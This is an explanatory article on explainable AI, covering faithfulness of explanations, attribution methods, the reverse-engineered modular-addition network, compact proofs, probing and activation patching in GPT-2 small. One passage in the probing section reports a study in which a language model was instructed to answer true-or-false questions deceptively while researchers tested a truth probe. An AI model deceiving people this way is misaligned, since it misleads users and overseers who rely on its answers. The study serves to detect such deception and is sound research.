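# Two approaches to explainable AI: reverse-engineering trained networks and training models to explain themselves

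## Two ways to explain a trained network, and how to judge them

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a field that tries to explain why AI systems do what they do, such as why a classifier rejected a loan application or why a language model wrote one word and not another. Most current systems are neural networks, which learn their behaviour from data rather than following instructions written by a programmer, so there is no list of reasons to consult. Researchers have taken two broad approaches. In one, they use mathematics and experiments to work out which algorithm a trained network has learned. In the other, they train a model to produce an explanation, such as a sentence, a set of named concepts or a report on its own internal state.

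### What a network computes

A neural network turns one list of numbers, the input, into another, the output, through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products and usually applies a simple non-linear function to the sums. A common choice, the ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The list of numbers that a layer computes for a given input is its activation. Training sets the weights by running the network on many examples, measuring how far the outputs are from the desired ones and shifting each weight slightly to reduce the error. Engineers choose the number of layers, the connections and the error measure, but not what the weights end up computing. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) distinguish the architecture that programmers specify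 from the structure that emerges in training, which is the part that needs explaining.

Today's language models are mostly transformers, networks that process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). First, the embedding turns each token into a long list of numbers. This list starts a running sum, called the residual stream, at that token's position in the text. Every later layer reads from the stream and adds its result to it. Attention layers move information from earlier positions to later ones, while the layers between them, called multilayer perceptrons, work on each position separately. Finally, the unembedding converts the final sum into a score for every possible next token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) bases its analysis of transformers on this stream. Because the stream is a sum of the layers' results, researchers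 can examine what any one layer contributed.

Anyone who has a network's file can read every weight and repeat the calculation exactly, but may still not know what the algorithm is. For example, a small network might have two inputs, a and b, two internal units, h₁ = ReLU(a − b) and h₂ = ReLU(b − a), and the output h₁ + h₂. Its file contains six weights: 1, −1, −1, 1, 1, 1. The algorithm is "take the difference and drop the sign", which isn't written anywhere in the file. Doubling the first four weights and halving the last two changes every number in the file but leaves the function the same. A reader can work out the algorithm from six weights, but this is much harder in a large model, which has billions.

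Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, compares the weights to a compiled program, the string of machine instructions that a processor runs (Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*). Networks are harder to decipher in one respect, which he explains in a talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*. Ordinary software once had readable source code, but training goes straight from an objective to the weights, so there is no source code to recover. The philosophers Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue in *What is Interpretability?* that complexity makes a network harder to understand but never less explainable, since a long causal account is still a causal account. Interpretation, on their view, means turning one explanation into another that people can follow.

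### From printed rules to trained explainers

Early AI programs hardly had this problem. MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised physicians on infections, reasoned with rules that its builders had written by hand. Their retrospective, *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, describes a RULE command that one of them added as a debugging aid. When MYCIN asked the physician a question, RULE displayed the rule under consideration, at first in the programming language LISP and later in English. A successor command, WHY, let the user trace the reasoning step by step up to the top goal, and HOW let the user trace it down through its branches. The displayed rule was the one the program was running, but users could not learn why it was medically sound, because MYCIN did not store that knowledge.

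A neural network has no such rules to print. In May 2017 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched an XAI programme with 11 developer teams. Gunning and Aha describe its range of strategies in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*. Teams could modify deep networks to learn more explainable features, or train a second network to generate explanations of the first. They could also build models with a more readable structure from the start, or experiment on a finished black box and infer a simpler model that approximated it.

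### What goes in, what comes out, what training rewards

Let x be a network's input, h its internal state (the activations) and y its output. An explanation E answers the question of why the network produced a particular y or what a particular part of h represents.

In reverse-engineering, the researcher starts from the weights and the activations h on many runs, including some deliberately disturbed ones. The result E is a claim about parts of the network, for instance that one group of units detects a repeated word and another group copies what followed it. The network under study is already trained, and the procedure does not reward E for sounding right. Researchers sometimes train a second network to break h into simpler pieces, but they train it to rebuild the activations, not to write explanations.

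In a trained explanation, a model takes x, h or y as input and has been trained to produce E. This model may be a separate network or the network being explained. Depending on the method, training may reward resemblance to explanations that people wrote, correct labels for intermediate concepts (as in concept bottlenecks), a right answer at the end of a chain of thought, or agreement between a report and some measurement of h. This choice matters because a model can often score well on the target without giving a true account of the computation.

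Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Position*, instead divide explanations by audience. A bank customer rejected by a credit-scoring system needs a simple explanation, while an engineer checking the system can use a complicated one if it is accurate. This division is independent of the one between reverse-engineering and trained explanation, because either approach can in principle serve either reader.

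### Faithful and plausible explanations

The standard terms for judging E come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that led to the model's output. Neither property implies the other. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that a text generator trained on human-written explanations will tend to produce plausible explanations, but they are not guaranteed to be faithful.

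An invented case shows how a convincing explanation can misstate why a network made a decision. A bank's classifier receives an applicant's income and postcode. It has learned the score s = 2 − 3p, where p is 1 if the postcode lies in a certain district and 0 otherwise, and it approves the loan when s is above zero. Income does not affect the score. The bank also trained a text generator on the reasons its loan officers gave in past cases. When an applicant from the district who earns 28,000 a year applies, the score is −1, the classifier rejects the application, and the generator prints "Declined because income is too low." Most people would accept that reason. People in the district tend to earn less, so the officers often wrote this sentence about them, and the generator learned from those examples to write it too.

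Changing one input at a time shows the mismatch. If the income rises to 60,000 and the postcode stays the same, the score is still −1 and the classifier still refuses. If the income stays at 28,000 and the postcode is outside the district, the score is 2 and the classifier approves. The printed sentence wrongly implied that a higher income would have helped.

Jacovi and Goldberg find three assumptions behind such tests throughout the literature. The first is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. The toy network above shows how this can fail, because a different network could find the larger of a and b and subtract the smaller, and no test on inputs and outputs would distinguish the two. The second is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar. The third is that parts of the input contribute independently.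 This would be false for a classifier that refused applicants for either a low income or the wrong postcode. If an applicant had both, correcting only one would not change the decision, and a careless tester would conclude that neither mattered.

People's opinions of an explanation cannot replace these tests. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that people who understood the model well enough to judge the explanation would not need it. Better user performance with explanations does not prove that the explanations are faithful either. As a counter-example, they imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust it, although the highlighting bears no relation to how the system decides. The DARPA programme planned to measure user satisfaction, task performance, trust and users' ability to predict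 what the system would do. Only the last comes close to a test of faithfulness.

Jacovi and Goldberg propose asking how faithful an explanation method is, for which tasks and on which inputs, because they do not expect any explanation to be strictly faithful. An explanation simplifies, so it will differ from the model on some inputs. This seems the fairer standard for both approaches, since a researcher's account of a circuit also leaves things out.

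### Scoring the parts of the input

The explanations most practitioners have seen are not purely of either type. Input-attribution methods score each part of x, such as a word or a pixel, for its influence on y.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, treats the model as a black box. To explain how the model classified a text, LIME deletes random sets of words, runs the model on each altered copy and fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original. The coefficients of the linear model are the explanation. In one demonstration, a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism reached 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that it relied on words from message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host", which made it a bad classifier despite its high accuracy. "Posting"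 occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. LIME can't explain every prediction, though. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", deleting patches of a photograph will not reveal that the model relies on the sepia tone.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, noticed that LIME and five other methods all explain a prediction as a baseline plus one contribution per feature (here, any part of the input). They proved that only one set of contributions meets three conditions. The contributions must add up to the model's output, a missing feature must receive nothing, and a feature's contribution must not fall when the model changes so that the feature matters more. These contributions are the Shapley values from game theory. Their method, SHAP, reveals the features one at a time, records how the expected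 output changes at each step, and averages each feature's changes over all possible orders.

In the loan example, SHAP can assign some of the blame to income even though the classifier ignores it. Suppose that half of all applicants live in the district, so that the average score is 0.5, and that 90% of those earning 28,000 live there. If income comes first, the expected score drops from 0.5 to −0.7, and the postcode then takes it to −1. If the postcode comes first, the score drops straight to −1 and income adds nothing. Averaging the two orders gives −0.6 for income and −0.9 for the postcode, so income gets two-fifths of the blame. A common shortcut, which treats the inputs as independent, gives income 0 and the postcode −1.5. Both calculations are correct. The first measures what an observer learns about the score from knowing the income, and the second measures how the classifier uses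 income. A user who sees only a bar chart may not know which of the two it shows.

Saliency maps do the same job for images, usually by using the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depend on the trained model. They replaced its weights with random values, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its maps with those of a properly trained network. Maps from plain gradients and a method called GradCAM changed substantially, so those methods passed. Maps from Guided Backprop, which discards negative gradient values as they pass back through the network, and from its hybrid with GradCAM barely changed even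 when every weight was random. These maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that needs no training and does not use the model. Other methods fell in between. After several blocks of layers were randomised, their maps still showed the outline of a bird, although the signs of the scores no longer matched the original.

There is some dispute about how much the checks prove. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the data and the task. Guided Backprop also passed when tested on purpose-built images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the checks necessary but not sufficient, so passing them does not establish much. The checks are still in use, and *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports that the maps from a newer method, SplitLRP, barely changed on two of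 three similarity measures after the last three layers of an image classifier were reset to an untrained state. That is a poor sign for a method meant to explain a trained model, even given the test's shortcomings.

Attribution is closer to reverse-engineering than to trained explanation, since it analyses a finished model without training on human-written reasons. But it covers only x and y, not what happens in h. Kästner and Crook illustrate this limit with CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on it. A heat map can highlight the label, but it cannot show why the label outweighed the fruit. Researchers who looked inside CLIP found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name.

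According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish this work on a network's internals from saliency maps. The term first appeared in public in 2020, when scepticism about saliency was growing, and a year later Elhage and colleagues defined the aim as reverse-engineering a transformer's computations. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes the goal as a complete specification of what a network computes, possibly as explicit as pseudocode. Usage has since loosened, and Saphra and Wiegreffe find the term applied to everything from causal analysis of internal states to any interpretability research. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) instead restricts it to falsifiable causal explanations that cover the process from end to end. Saphra and Wiegreffe note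 that most of the field's early work would not meet a standard that strict.

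## Recovering a complete algorithm from a small network

Reverse-engineering aims to specify fully what a network computes, and it has come closest with a small network that adds numbers modulo 113. The numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again at 0, like hours on a clock. For example, 50 + 80 is 130, which becomes 17 after subtracting 113. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on this task and worked out its algorithm from the weights.

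The network receives three tokens (a, b and an equals sign) and scores each of the 113 possible answers. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of a and b and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training question right but did badly on the others, which suggests it had memorised the examples. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, test accuracy rose abruptly to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

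### Adding by turning around a circle

The network had learned to turn numbers into angles and add the angles. It did this on five circles at once, with frequencies k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On the circle with frequency k, the number a sits at the angle 2πka/113, so consecutive numbers are k steps apart on a circle of 113 steps.

Let A, B and C be the angles of a, b and a candidate answer c on one of these circles. The calculation has three steps:

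1. The embedding converts a and b into cos A, sin A, cos B and sin B.
2. The attention layer and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle. The identities are cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B and sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B.
3. The output weights compare the summed angle with the angle of each candidate, since cos(A + B − C) = cos(A + B) cos C + sin(A + B) sin C. For any given c, cos C and sin C are fixed numbers, so the weights can store them.

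The network then adds up the results from all the circles:

score(c) = Σₖ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

Here αₖ is a positive weight for frequency k.

With a = 50 and b = 80, the circle for k = 14 has 50 at 70.1° and 80 at 328.1°. The angles add up to 398.2°, which is equivalent to 38.2°, the angle for 17. The sum also matches the angle for 17 on the other four circles. When c is 17, a + b − c is 113, so every cosine is cos(2πk), which equals 1 for any whole number k. The table compares 17 with three wrong answers and gives the totals for equal weights.

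| Answer c | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 33 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

One circle would not be enough. At k = 14 the answer 25 scores 0.998, almost as much as 17, and it falls clearly behind only when the other circles are added. With equal weights, the next-highest total after 17 is 2.59, shared by 33 and 1. The network's real weights are unequal, but 17 has the highest total with any positive weights, because 113 is prime and so no other answer brings any cosine up to 1.

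### Evidence from the weights and from deletions

Nanda and colleagues first looked for repeating patterns using the Fourier transform, which splits a list of numbers into waves. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies in the embedding weights had a noticeable size, and the later parts of the network used five of those. The weights leading from the MLP to the scores consisted almost entirely of cosines and sines at the same five frequencies. The researchers measured the MLP's activations along these directions and found that cos(A + B) and sin(A + B), which the algorithm requires, explained 93–98% of the variance. The full score formula explained 95% of the variance in the network's scores.

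A pattern in the weights might still play no part in the answers, so the researchers also tested the network by deleting parts of its computation. Removing the key frequencies from the scores reduced performance to chance. Removing everything except the key frequencies lowered the loss (the error that training minimises) by 70%, a small improvement in absolute terms because the loss was only about 0.0000002 to begin with. A stronger result came from the MLP, where the five frequencies take up ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each. Deleting those ten directions raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than guessing evenly among the 113 answers. The researchers also replaced 433 of the MLP's 512 neurons with simple trigonometric formulas, and accuracy did not change.

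Once they knew the key frequencies, they could look for the algorithm earlier in training. They computed a "restricted loss", which uses only the key frequencies, and an "excluded loss", which removes them and scores the network on its training questions. Removing a few frequencies should badly damage a network that adds angles but do little harm to one that has memorised its answers.

For the first 1,400 passes, the excluded loss fell along with the ordinary training loss, as expected from memorisation. From then to about pass 9,400, the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, while the test loss stayed flat. The circular algorithm was therefore forming long before the test results improved. Test performance jumped only in the next phase, when the network lost its memorised answers. Nanda and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training,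 because the circular algorithm needs smaller weights than memorisation does.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, says researchers have demonstrated such progress measures most completely in grokking. It also notes that they usually derive the measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages of training. Nanda and colleagues could not have predicted when the jump would come.

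### Clocks, pizzas and rough remainders

Nanda and colleagues knew what entered the MLP in the second step and what came out, but not how its neurons turned one into the other, although they wrote that they had fully reverse-engineered the algorithm. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, then found a network that seemed to do this step differently. They used "clock" for the method Nanda and colleagues had described and "pizza" for the new one.

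The clock method requires multiplying cos A by cos B, which attention can do. Zhong and colleagues trained a network whose attention was fixed to give a and b equal weight. This network takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. On a clock face, 1 and 5 add up to 6, as do 2 and 4, and the midpoints of both pairs lie on the line through the centre and 3. Every other total has its own line, so the network can find the answer from the line the midpoint is on. The method fails for numbers directly opposite each other, because their midpoint is always the centre. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although their totals differ.

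In the formula, this weakness appears as an extra factor. Zhong and colleagues worked modulo 59, where the pizza score on one circle is

|cos(πk(a − b)/59)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/59)

The clock score lacks the first factor, so it does not depend on how far apart a and b are. When the researchers cut the fixed-attention network down to a single circle, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its scores and the clock formula 75%. The network's accuracy was only 33% with one circle but 91% with three, because different circles give weak scores at different distances between a and b. The researchers then mixed fixed and learned attention in different proportions. Scores tended to be closer to the pizza formula in networks with mostly fixed attention and closer to the clock formula in those with mostly learned attention.

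Only about a third of Zhong and colleagues' one-layer networks met their test for arranging numbers in circles. Some of the others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers did not analyse most of these. So even for this task, the known algorithms do not cover every network that solves it.

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, worked out what the MLP does in a pizza network. It works like estimating the area under a curve by filling it with thin rectangles. Each neuron contributes one rectangle, and the total area is proportional to cos(A + B − C), the score the network needs. They also found that the clock formula explained 98% of the variance in the network's final scores, against 86% for the pizza formula, so someone who looked only at the scores could easily have mistaken this network for a clock. Most neurons carry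 a weaker wave at twice their main frequency, which helps compensate for the pizza algorithm's weakness when the two numbers are nearly opposite.

In two papers from 2025, largely the same researchers argue that the clock and the pizza are really the same algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) compares both to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each circle gives the network a rough version of a remainder. In the example above, the circle for k = 14 favours 17 but also 9 and 25, and the other circles narrow down the answer. This description fitted MLPs and transformers with one to four layers. The researchers also proved that the number of frequencies a network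 needs for a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. They could not explain why some simpler networks learn every possible frequency instead.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that clocks do not occur naturally in trained networks. They grouped the neurons that share a frequency and plotted each group's inputs for every pair of numbers. A clock should produce a circle, and a pizza should produce a filled disc. Both kinds of network produced a disc, including the clock model that Zhong and colleagues had published, and the result held across hundreds of trained networks. This may not contradict the earlier measurements, since Zhong and colleagues relied mainly on the final scores, which can look like a clock's even when the neurons work like a pizza's.

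The circles and the final score formula still hold after these findings, at least for the networks that use circles, but the account of the middle step does not, even though the network is tiny and the original deletion tests succeeded. Other researchers have shown that several incompatible circuits can pass the same tests on one small network.

### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

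If several accounts fit the same network, researchers need a way to rank them. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues proposed turning each account into a proof about the network's accuracy. They write a program that reads the weights and returns a number that can never be higher than the true accuracy. The simplest such program runs the network on every possible input. It gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network, but it takes a very long time.

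A program based on an account of the algorithm can treat many inputs as a single case, which makes the proof shorter. But where the account is incomplete or slightly wrong, the proof has to assume the worst case, and the guaranteed accuracy drops. A good account should therefore allow a proof that is short and tight (the guaranteed accuracy is close to the true accuracy). *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) interprets shortness as the simplicity of an explanation and tightness as its accuracy.

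Gross and colleagues started with a task other than modular addition, training 151 one-layer transformers without MLPs to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. These networks give about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the next one down, and then copy whatever they attend to. The table gives the average results of three kinds of proof for these networks and for networks that picked the largest of 20 numbers.

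| Proof | Operations, 4 numbers | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations, 20 numbers | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2¹⁴⁸ | infeasible |
| Use part of the account | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2²⁹ | 88.4% |
| Use more of the account | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2²⁴ | 56.1% |

Partial understanding of the network made the proof for four numbers about four million times shorter and lowered the guarantee by less than five percentage points. The next step made the proof another 16 times shorter but lowered the guarantee by 25 points, because the account of the network was not exact. Among proofs of the same length, those for networks that matched the account more closely gave tighter guarantees, which suggests that tightness measures how faithful an account is.

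With 20 numbers, the proofs based on understanding grew only slightly, but their guarantees became looser. These experiments enlarged the input but kept the network at one layer, and Gross and colleagues left open whether the method would work on larger networks. They found reason to doubt that it would, because a proof that approximates several weight matrices separately must assume that the small errors combine in the worst possible way. In one attempt, the resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. More layers would give errors more chances to compound.

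Later work has extended the method to harder tasks, still on small networks. Yip and colleagues proved from the weights alone that the rectangles in their pizza network miss the true area by at most 48–70%, depending on the frequency, while the actual error was 3–5%. The bound is below 100%, so their account evidently explained something. It is loose because they had no efficient way to show that errors in neighbouring rectangles partly cancel.

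Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used proofs to settle a dispute about how networks combine two rearrangements of a set of objects into one. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), such a network represents each rearrangement as a matrix and multiplies the matrices, and addition on circles is a special case of this. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) recreated the set-up exactly but concluded that the network sorts rearrangements into subsets called cosets. Wu and colleagues found structure that both papers had missed and combined the two accounts. For rearrangements of five objects, their proof ran three times faster than trying every input, but it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for only 45% of the networks. They could not get a useful guarantee from either earlier explanation alone.

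Progress towards larger models has been slow. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) tries to build proofs from a crosscoder, a second network that rebuilds the activations of several layers from a shared set of features, but it does not produce a formal proof. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves a more modest claim, that a mechanism found on one input also operates on slightly altered versions of that input. It does this across four layers of a purpose-built transformer.

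### Why language models are harder

All these researchers knew the correct answer to every input before they examined the network. They could guess that a network might use circles, because addition modulo 113 is circular, and then check the guess against a formula. There is no formula for the next word of a news article or a reply to a customer. Compact proofs depend even more directly on having a formula, since Gross and colleagues can only prove things about performance that they can specify formally.

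Researchers also can't check a language model's response to every input. Nanda and colleagues could plot a neuron's response to all 12,769 questions and see the waves, but a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 6 × 10¹⁸ possible four-token prompts.

Larger models are also harder to reverse-engineer. The addition network uses nearly all of its parts for one task, and Nanda and colleagues still needed a great deal of manual work to understand it. They warn that larger models contain more and larger circuits, and that their progress measures apply only to small networks on this one task. Knowing the formula for a task also doesn't reveal the method a model uses. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, does ordinary addition along parallel paths, one for the rough size of the total and another for its last digit. For most of what a language model does, researchers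 have to choose a narrow behaviour, decide for themselves what counts as a correct result, and infer the mechanism from the effects of disturbing the activations.

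## Finding causes by changing activations

When there is no formula for the correct answer, researchers test a proposed mechanism in a language model by changing the model's activations and observing the output. Many researchers began by only reading the activations, which is easier. Reading shows what information an activation contains, but not whether the network uses it.

### Why reading an activation is not enough

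A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property of the input from an activation h. A linear probe computes w·h + b, where w and b are learned, and predicts "yes" if the result is above zero. To find out whether a model stores the tense of a sentence, a researcher collects activations for many sentences, labels each one past or present, trains the probe on some of them and tests it on the rest. High accuracy means the probe can recover the tense from h.

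A network may not use information that a probe can read from its activations. The bank's classifier in the earlier example scored applicants by postcode alone. Suppose a larger version copied the applicant's income into a hidden unit but gave that unit a weight of zero in the score. A probe could read the income perfectly, yet changing that unit would not alter any decision. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that real activations can hold such leftovers from earlier processing. More complex probes may also infer features that the network itself does not use, according to the review *Probing Classifiers* (2021).

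Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, created this situation on purpose. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences so that tense could not help with the task. A probe of one of these networks still recovered the tense of new sentences with 82.8% accuracy (guessing would give 50%), compared with 82.9% for a network trained on the same amount of text in mixed tenses. Much of the information came from word embeddings already trained on other text. When the researchers started from random embeddings instead, a similar probe reached only 61%.

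More recently, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested whether the features a probe relies on are the ones the model uses. They studied a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model, while the model was instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They split the activations into thousands of features and ranked these twice, by how closely they aligned with the probe and by how strongly the model's answer responded to them. Only about 12% of the top features appeared on both lists. Removing features on both lists changed 13–27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed, compared with 6% for features only on the probe's list and 1% for random features. The gap between shared and probe-only features was smaller, at 12.2% against 8.5%, when the researchers chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the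 other. The probe's features therefore had some effect on the answers, but its weights were a poor guide to which ones mattered.

Probes can also miss information that a network uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined an image model that counts objects. In the middle layers, changing the activations at the objects' positions altered the answer, although probes recovered little about the count from them. In the last layer, probes could read the count from the activations at those positions, but changing them had no effect on the answer.

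### Ablation and activation patching

To find out what a network uses, researchers overwrite an activation during a run and let the later layers continue from the new value. Let h(x) be the activation at one chosen place when the input is x, for instance the output of one attention head at the last word. The researcher replaces h(x) with some other value v:

- In zero ablation, v is 0.
- In mean ablation, v is the average of h over many inputs.
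- In activation patching, v is h(x′), the activation at the same place for another input x′.

Zero ablation is the simplest method, but zero may be far from any value the later layers normally receive, so the output can change merely because the input to those layers is unusual. Mean ablation removes only what varies between inputs. Activation patching is more selective still, because the researcher chooses exactly how x and x′ differ.

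Take x = "Paris is the capital of" and x′ = "Rome is the capital of". The experiment has four steps:

1. Run the model on x and record its output.
2. Run it on x′, record its output and save h(x′).
3. Run it on x again, but replace h(x) with h(x′) and compute everything after that point from the new value.
4. Compare the outputs.

A common measure of the output is a difference between two scores, here D = score("France") − score("Italy"). The effect of the patch, as a share of the full difference between the prompts, is

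effect = [D(x) − D(x; h ← h(x′))] / [D(x) − D(x′)]

The effect is 0 if the patch does nothing and 1 if the model now answers as it would for Rome. Suppose D is 4 for the Paris prompt, −3 for the Rome prompt and −1.6 after the patch. The effect is then 5.6/7, or 80%, and the model now prefers "Italy".

Researchers usually repeat this at every layer and word position. Two results are known in advance. Replacing the residual stream at "Paris" just after the embedding has an effect of 1, because the prompts differ nowhere else. Replacing it at "of" after the last layer also has an effect of 1, because the model computes the next word from that value alone. The useful results come from the layers in between, where the effect shrinks at "Paris" and grows at "of" as attention heads move the information across. Researchers have since trained language models to predict the results of these experiments.

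The choice of prompts limits what patching can find. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note that swapping one political leader for another in the prompt reveals the components that handle the leader's identity, but not those that determine that the answer should be a country. The second group does the same thing in both runs, so exchanging its activations has no effect.

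The direction of the patch matters too. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish putting activations from a corrupted prompt into a normal run, which shows what is necessary for the answer, from putting normal activations into a corrupted run, which shows what is sufficient to restore it. Suppose two heads feed a third. If the third needs the right signal from both, corrupting either head spoils the answer, but restoring only one does not repair it. If one good signal is enough, corrupting one head does not change the answer, but restoring one repairs it. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these techniques for non-experts, infers from an unchanged output that the relevant information was elsewhere, but that inference would be wrong if only one head were restored in a network that needs both signals.

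### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known early use of these methods on a language model. It examines GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, which is tiny by current standards. The model had to predict the next word of prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is the indirect object, "Mary". GPT-2 small scored the right name higher than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56.

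Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output using path patching, which changes the signal one component sends to another without changing its other outgoing signals. They first found the heads that directly raised the score of "Mary", then the heads that influenced those, and so on. They ended up with 26 heads in seven groups.

| Heads | Where they attend | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | From the word after the first "John" to the first "John" | Record which word came before |
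| Duplicate-token | From the second "John" to the first | Signal that the name is a repeat, and where it first stood |
| Induction | From the second "John" to the word after the first | Send the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | From the last word to the second "John" | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | From the last word to "Mary" | Raise the score of "Mary" |
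| Negative name mover | From the last word to "Mary" | Lower the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | Varies | Copy the name if the name movers fail |

The algorithm is to find the names, discard any that occur twice and output the one left over. To test whether the 26 heads were enough, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of each remaining head with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. The circuit kept 87% of the original score difference. They left the MLPs intact in this test and did not explain what the MLPs contribute to the task, although removing all the MLPs after the first layer made the model fail.

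Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by accident. When they removed all the name movers at once, the score difference fell by only 5%, because eight other heads took over the copying. An experimenter who tested the name movers only by removing them would have thought them unimportant. Heimersheim and Nanda report that such compensation is usually incomplete; in one study, backups restored about 70% of the lost effect.

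Because of these backups, Wang and colleagues also required a circuit to behave like the full model when they removed the same heads from both. Removing random sets of heads or whole groups caused no serious mismatch. But when they searched for the worst set of heads to remove, the two differed by up to 3.09, which is 87% of the original score difference. A simpler circuit without backup or negative heads matched the full model more closely before any removals, with a gap of 0.1 compared with 0.46, but random removals showed that it was incomplete. A close match before removals is therefore weak evidence that a circuit is complete.

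The account did lead to a successful prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting which name is repeated, repeating both names should cause errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of cases in which the model rated the wrong name as more likely from 0.7% to 23%. When the added sentence mentioned "John" instead, the share was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

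### How the result depends on the ablation

The 87% score comes from one particular way of switching off the other heads. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, repeated the test with other reasonable choices and got scores from below 0% to above 100%. A negative score means the circuit ranks the wrong name above the right one, and a score above 100% means it ranks the right name higher by a wider margin than the whole model does. Patching in activations from another prompt instead of averages lowered the score, and so did ablating heads at every word position, including those where the circuit was supposed to use them. Cutting individual connections instead of whole heads raised the median well above 100%, even though this version best fits the circuit Wang and colleagues proposed. The score also varied widely between sentences,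 so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

Some of this variation arises because different kinds of ablation test different things. Miller and colleagues tested a tiny transformer whose weights a compiler had written from a known program, so they knew exactly what it did. One of its connections carried only each word's position, which is the same for every input of a given length. This connection appears essential under zero ablation, which destroys that information, but irrelevant under patching, which replaces it with an identical copy. When the researchers used one kind of ablation throughout, three automatic search methods all recovered the correct circuit perfectly. They concluded that defining a circuit requires specifying the ablation as well as the prompts. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found the same sensitivity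 in real language models, where zero ablation and patching disagreed completely about the same neurons.

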